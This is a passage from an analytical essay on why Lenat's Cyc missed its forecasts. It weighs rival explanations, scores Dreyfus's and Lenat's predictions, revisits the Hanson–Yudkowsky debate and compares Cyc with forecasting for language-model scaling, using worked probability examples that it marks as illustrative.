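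Time lost to contracts can explain a delay, but not why reading had still not taken over from hand-encoding decades later. If lost time were the main cause, Cyc should have crossed the threshold once it had received the planned amount of work, which Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated at 200 person-years. The staff had put in 1,000 person-years by 2018. Even if only half of those advanced the main goal, that is two and a half times the estimate.

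Secrecy explains some of Cyc's other problems better than it explains the missed threshold. Liu reports that Lenat never published the code for AM or EURISKO, and that most of the public documentation on Cyc disappeared between 2014 and 2016. Outsiders couldn't find errors in a system they couldn't examine, and few wanted to build on it. It is much less clear whether they could have taught it to read. Cycorp did try an online game, FACTory, in which players judged whether statements were true, and Lenat said some people played for 50 hours a month. MIT's Open Mind Common Sense project was far more open and had collected everyday facts from online volunteers since 1999, but it didn't lead to a system that learned by reading either.

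The idea that Cyc was simply too small is harder to test. It eventually reached the size that its builders had estimated, around 1990, would be enough. Someone who now says it needed a billion assertions may be right, but if a billion didn't work, they could then say it needed ten billion.

### Learning from text first

The last explanation is that Lenat had the order backwards, and that a system can get common sense from text without being given it first. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a huge amount of data tend to beat elaborate models with less. Their main examples were speech recognition and machine translation, where people's ordinary work had already produced large amounts of data. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton made the broader argument that researchers in chess,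 Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods that used more computing power had overtaken those programs.

For decades Lenat had rejected the neural-network route because he thought a system that starts with little knowledge can't learn much. In 1991 he and Feigenbaum listed several wishful thoughts, including the hope that a neural network might work if only it were big enough. Lenat often called such methods a "free lunch". Liu objects that they took decades of work on data and training, and a leading model came to cost about $100 million to train.

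Language models have shown that hand entry doesn't have to come first. This refutes a central premise of Lenat's forecast, but it doesn't by itself explain why Cyc failed, because in principle both routes could have worked. It is also weak evidence about whether his choice was reasonable in 1984, when nobody had enough computing power or digital text to train a modern language model. His later decisions are easier to criticize, because by the late 2010s he could see what learning from text was achieving and still described it as shallow.

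Liu adds an argument from how predictable English is. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits of information. Real English carries only about 0.8, because most characters are easy to guess from what came before. Neural networks can get down to about 1 bit per character, so they have captured this share of the predictability:

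(4.75 − 1.0) ÷ (4.75 − 0.8) ≈ 95 percent

In 2017 Lenat compared language to an iceberg, with the unspoken context as the lower 99 percent. Liu finds it hard to believe that networks could predict text as well as they do while missing nearly all of that context. This argument is weakened because much of text's predictability comes from spelling and common phrases, and the last few percent of it may take the most understanding. Models' performance on new questions is better evidence of whether they capture the context.

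### The critics' own forecasts

McDermott, Smith, Brooks, Halevy and Sutton made general claims about what works and gave no date by which Cyc would fail. Of the critics discussed here, only Dreyfus made forecasts specific enough to compare with Lenat's.

| Dreyfus's forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project will not achieve intelligent machines (1986, with his brother Stuart) | About 1992, when the project's ten years ended | Met |
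| The dream of general intelligence from explicit representations will be over (1992) | End of the century | Met, if "over" means that most researchers had given it up |
| Neural networks will probably fail as well (1992) | None | No deadline to score, but events have gone strongly against it |
| Brain-inspired learning is very unlikely to make substantial progress (1992) | The "foreseeable future" | Too vague to score |

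Taken literally, the second forecast was a miss, because Lenat had not given up by 2000 and never did. But Dreyfus was clearly right that Cyc wouldn't rescue the symbolic approach in the 1990s, and he said so when Lenat was giving it a 60 percent chance.

Dreyfus welcomed neural networks as an alternative to rules, but thought the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". He told a story, possibly a legend, about an army network that seemed to have learned to pick out photographs of tanks in a forest but was actually distinguishing sunny days from cloudy ones. He concluded that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared much of their structure and concerns, and he considered building one at least as unlikely as capturing common sense in symbols. Language models generalize across ordinary language far better than his argument suggested they would, though he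 could still have said that they don't act and learn in the world as people do.

Dreyfus doubted Cyc and neural networks for much the same reasons. His argument would have ruled out language models as well as Cyc, and it was wrong about language models, so Cyc's failure is poor evidence that the argument is sound.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Cyc's failure alone does little to distinguish between explanations for it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone initially considers two explanations equally likely. Cyc had a 95 percent chance of failing if the first is true and common sense is a bodily skill, and a 90 percent chance if the second is true and translation is a separate problem. After the failure, the odds in favor of the first are 95 to 90, barely better than even.

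The success of language models is much better evidence for choosing between the two explanations. If a program had only a 5 percent chance of getting common sense from text under the bodily explanation, and a 50 percent chance under the other, that success shifts the odds by a factor of ten toward the other. The real percentages are debatable, but they would still shift the odds in the same direction.

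The evidence counts heavily against the explanations that verbal common sense requires a body and that Cyc merely needed the amount of work its builders had planned. It suggests that slow inference and poor translation were both real obstacles. It can't yet show whether people could in principle write down enough common sense for a system to read, because Cyc had trouble using what it already contained.

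An experiment could help settle this. Cycorp could have a current language model translate a large, varied set of texts into CycL, add the results without human correction, and then ask Cyc new questions about the texts. If Cyc answered well, translation was probably the main barrier. If the translations were accurate but Cyc still couldn't answer, the problem would be its inference or its other knowledge. If even a very good translator kept losing the meaning of ordinary passages, Dreyfus and Liu would have better evidence that CycL can't express that meaning.

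## What a forecaster can infer from the record

A forecaster can learn from Cyc without settling why it failed. Some weaknesses in Lenat's forecast came from how he made it, and would have been there even if Cyc had learned to read.

### Size and ability need separate forecasts

In 1989 Lenat forecast how big Cyc would be and what it would be able to do at that size. Nearly all that the project published was a count of assertions, which tests only the forecast of size. A forecaster couldn't have inferred from that count that Cyc would still be unable to read when it passed ten million assertions.

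The staff could have tested the second part separately by setting aside a few hundred pages of ordinary text, running Cyc's language software on them each time the knowledge base doubled, and timing how long people took to correct the results. If, for example, a page took 60 minutes to correct at one million assertions, and writing the same page in CycL by hand took 40, reading would become faster than hand entry once the correction time fell below 40 minutes.

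| Fall in correction time per doubling | Doublings needed | Size at which reading overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 14 million |
| 5% | 7.9 | 240 million |
| 2% | 20 | 1.1 trillion |

The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on a number that nobody measured. Measuring it wouldn't have taken long. After three doublings, the correction time would have fallen by 27 percent in the first case and 6 percent in the last, and a few hundred pages should be enough to tell the two apart.

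This test works less well if there is a sharp threshold. When a passage requires ten unstated facts at once, the correction time might hardly change until Cyc has most of them. The share of the required facts that Cyc has would then be a better measure, because it rises long before Cyc handles whole passages correctly.

### Ten years without a threshold

Suppose that in 1984 someone gives even odds that a reading threshold exists within Cyc's reach. If it exists, Cyc should cross it within ten years unless the work is delayed, which has probability *d*. If it doesn't exist, Cyc can't cross it. After ten years without a crossing, the odds that the threshold exists are therefore *d* to 1, a probability of *d* ÷ (1 + *d*).

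| Chance of delay | Chance of crossing by 1994, as seen in 1984 | Threshold exists, after 10 years without it | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 35% | 23% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 20% | 38% | 26% | 11% |

The last two columns assume the same chance of delay in every later decade.

Someone who had allowed for a 60 percent chance of delay could reasonably have kept much of their confidence in the theory in 1994, but they would have given Cyc only a 20 percent chance of reaching the crossover by then. Lenat wrote that he expected the crossover by the end of 1994, which implies a small chance of delay, so missing that date should have greatly reduced confidence in his theory. A forecaster who was confident about the date can't consistently say afterward that delay was always likely.

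A forecaster can also avoid updating by raising the estimated chance of delay after every miss. A slippage ratio that stays near 1 is a rough sign of this.

### An early sign, and what silence is worth

Lenat's supporters and critics both expected Cyc to be unable to read before 1994, so its inability to read in those years was not evidence for either side. A forecaster who has to wait ten years for an answer should look for an earlier result that the two sides predict differently.

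In 1985, Lenat and colleagues guessed that the number of new common-sense frames per article would fall from dozens to about 0.1. They wrote that if the number didn't fall, this would be "an interesting finding about common sense". But they don't seem to have published a later figure.

Suppose the count had an 80 percent chance of falling clearly within three years if the theory was right, and a 30 percent chance if it was wrong. For a forecaster who started at even odds, a count that stayed high would have lowered the probability of a threshold to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7), or 22 percent. Someone who allowed a 30 percent chance of delay would learn about as much from waiting the full ten years.

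The lack of a report is also evidence, though weaker. If the team would have published a falling count nine times out of ten, and a count that stayed high only four times out of ten, then a forecaster who gave a falling count a 50 percent chance should lower that to 14 percent after hearing nothing. The real effect should be smaller, because once the staff were writing about weddings and supermarkets, they had no articles to count and so nothing to report.

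### Who was supposed to apply the failure conditions?

The 1985 plan was unusually candid about how it could fail. Under the plan, the team would hire its large staff of knowledge enterers only after reaching the first four targets. But the team had defined two of those targets, the language and the use of analogies, as goals it could approach but never finish, so nobody could have said for certain whether the time to hire had come.

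The people who wrote the conditions would also have had to act on them, and by 1993 they saw the project differently. The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *I Heart Cyc*, quotes a passage from that year in which Guha and Lenat call Cyc an engineering effort and deny that it is "an experiment whose sole purpose is to test a hypothesis". That is a respectable way to run a project, but engineers building something useful have little reason to stop when a hypothesis behind it starts to look doubtful.

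A later reader can still use the conditions to judge the project. But the conditions make a forecast more likely to come true only if someone outside the project, such as a funder, is willing to check them on a fixed date and cut funding if the project has fallen short.

### Ten misses by one person

The misses among the table's ten forecasts from 1985 to 1990 are not separate failures. Lenat wrote or co-wrote all ten forecasts, about one project, while he was seeking support for it. If he was too optimistic in one, he was probably too optimistic in the rest.

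A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that *n* correlated ones are worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two forecasts. For ten forecasts, the result is 1.2 if *r* is 0.8, and still only 1.8 if *r* is 0.5.

The chance of success a forecaster gives the next project depends heavily on how many independent failures Cyc's record counts as. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates that chance as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which gives 1 in 12 after ten independent failures and 1 in 3 after one. Cyc's record is much closer to one failure. It also isn't a random draw, since people write histories of Cyc partly because it missed so badly.

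There is another gap in the record. Commenting on *Disappointment in the Future*, a post about predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Hanson wrote that scoring forecasts properly takes a probability for each one and somebody else's forecast of the same things. Lenat rarely gave probabilities, and the few that survive point in different directions. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), makes the difference plain:

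- The 60 percent chance of success that Lenat gave on television scores 0.6² = 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets for saying 50 percent.
- The 10 to 20 percent that Lenat reportedly estimated in 1983 scores between 0.01 and 0.04, which is very good.

"Success" may not have meant the same thing both times, and the 1983 estimate comes from a profile published in 2001. Still, an overconfident forecaster and someone who knowingly took a long shot could both fail in the same way.

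### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

Hanson's post was part of a long debate in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on a blog they shared. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky had suggested that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since been "wasting his life on Cyc".

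Hanson replied that anyone who admired EURISKO that much should take seriously the lesson its author drew from it, that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson had a stake in this lesson, because if knowledge matters more than design, a brilliant new design can't put one small team far ahead of everyone else. The team's program would still have a vast amount to learn.

Hanson's defense was more careful than its title suggests. He defended Lenat's direction but not his predicted dates, writing that Cyc seemed to have only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. He also listed the usual complaints about Cyc, including its logic-like notation, its choice of encyclopedia articles and its secrecy, and answered that any large project would attract such disputes.

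Yudkowsky thought the direction was hopeless. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still count, but in his view the rest of its contents were "fake knowledge" that only looked meaningful to people who read the names. Hanson objected that if someone replaced every word you heard or spoke with a new random one, you couldn't hold a conversation either.

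I don't think the test settles much, because it doesn't distinguish Cyc from systems that work. A language model also receives its text as arbitrary code numbers. It learns which words go together from an enormous number of examples of people using them, and Cyc never had anything comparable.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's expectations were easier to check. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. He also predicted that AI systems would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, according to a comment by Zack M. Davis on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). Instead, language models learned to use ordinary writing first. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc "still doesn't learn fast" and suggested that it might need more content, different content or a different format. Yudkowsky said that year that the case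 for Cyc had been "incrementally more and more falsified", which roughly matches the decline in belief in the table above.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the whole debate, finds that Hanson probably did a little better overall, though the evidence above seems to favor Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson had written in 2011 that AI usually advanced when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously, and that future systems would owe most of their ability to huge amounts of content and computing power. That fairly describes what happened next. One reader of the scoring thought this was too generous to Hanson, since his view seemed to imply that deep learning couldn't work at all.

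Lenat was likewise right that reading takes a great deal of knowledge, but wrong that people had to write it down first. A good argument that something is necessary can easily make a particular way of getting it look more plausible than it is, so a forecaster should give the need and the method separate probabilities. If the need is 90 percent likely to be real and the method has a 20 percent chance of meeting it, the chance that both come true is 18 percent.

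Zack Davis warned that judging afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" by events is too subjective to count as a track record, because almost anyone can interpret the events so that their side expected them. His warning applies to all of these verdicts.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how to use past cases. Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it and refuses to consider any other. Hanson answered that past cases still supply a useful starting estimate, if a weak one. Cyc shows why both had a point. It could count as a hand-coded AI system, a ten-year research project, a forecast by a project's own leader, or a bet that enough of something would produce intelligence, and each suggests a different lesson for the next case.

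### Is scaling language models the same kind of bet?

The last of those descriptions also fits the companies that train language models, which have bet on the quantity of text, computing power and network size. In 2020 a skeptic who remembered Cyc could reasonably have called this another knowledge pump.

Unlike Cyc's builders, developers of language models can measure progress continuously. They track a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose the loss falls by 10 percent for every tenfold increase in computing power. A team can train three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the last, see the loss go from 3.00 to 2.70 to 2.43, and predict about 2.19 for the next model before paying to train it. If that model comes out at 2.40, the team knows immediately that something is wrong. Cyc's builders had no equivalent measure and had to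 build nearly the whole knowledge base before they could find out whether the idea worked.

There are also public tests that outsiders can run, and forecasts of the results get an answer within months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with what models actually scored:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
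| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters came very close on mathematics and were 20 points too low on security. In both cases they could learn from the result and forecast again the following year. Lenat's forecasts could be checked only after about five years, and in the meantime the project published nothing that would have helped anyone correct them.

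However, a forecast of loss, like a count of Cyc's assertions, is not a forecast of ability. Loss measures how well a model predicts, and somebody still has to show that a model with a loss of 2.19 can do a particular job. If the job takes ten correct steps in a row, success can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, as Cyc's reading ability was supposed to, even while the loss falls smoothly. A high test score doesn't guarantee that the model will be useful at work, either.

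Forecasters often have a stake in the answer, as Lenat did. Goals can also shift. When models have nearly mastered a test, developers move on to a harder one, which is sensible but makes it easy to forget what the old test was supposed to show.

So far, the bet on scaling has succeeded and the bet on hand entry hasn't. The resemblance between them was a good reason to ask for evidence in 2020, but not to ignore that evidence once it arrived.

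### Do AI forecasts run too early?

AI forecasters can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, so Cyc doesn't justify pushing all their dates back. Hanson's own record is a good example. He once asked researchers how far their fields had come toward human-level ability over the previous 20 years, and used the answers to support a timeline of around 300 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, estimated 5 percent. At that rate, the whole distance to human-level analogy would take 400 years.

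In the discussion under Jotto999's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano reported giving an OpenAI model ten random letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell's program worked on. The model got nine right. It failed to work out what "z" should become if "a" becomes "ab", where the intended answer was presumably "zy". Letter puzzles are only a small part of analogical reasoning, but ten random ones are still a better test than an intuitive guess at a percentage. A forecaster who had learned from Cyc to double every AI timeline would have changed the 400-year estimate to 800 years.

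More recent forecasters haven't consistently predicted progress too early either. In Epoch AI's comparison, the median forecast for 2025 was too low on all three tests in the table above, even though the forecasters expected fast progress. On FrontierMath, they predicted 40 percent from a starting score of 2 percent, which rose to 24 percent when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Another forecaster was somewhat too optimistic about test scores for the same year but much too pessimistic about AI revenue.

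Forecasts of what AI won't do can also be too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted several limits for the year, including that AI would not play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. By August that prediction already seemed wrong, since Anthropic's model Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play.

These were short-range forecasts, made while progress was easy to measure, so they don't show that a ten-year forecast like Lenat's deserves more trust. The leaders of AI companies are in the position closest to Lenat's, because they are forecasting their own projects. Cyc's record is some reason to discount a date predicted by the head of a project, especially when nothing measurable is due before then, but it is hardly any reason to discount dates predicted by other people.
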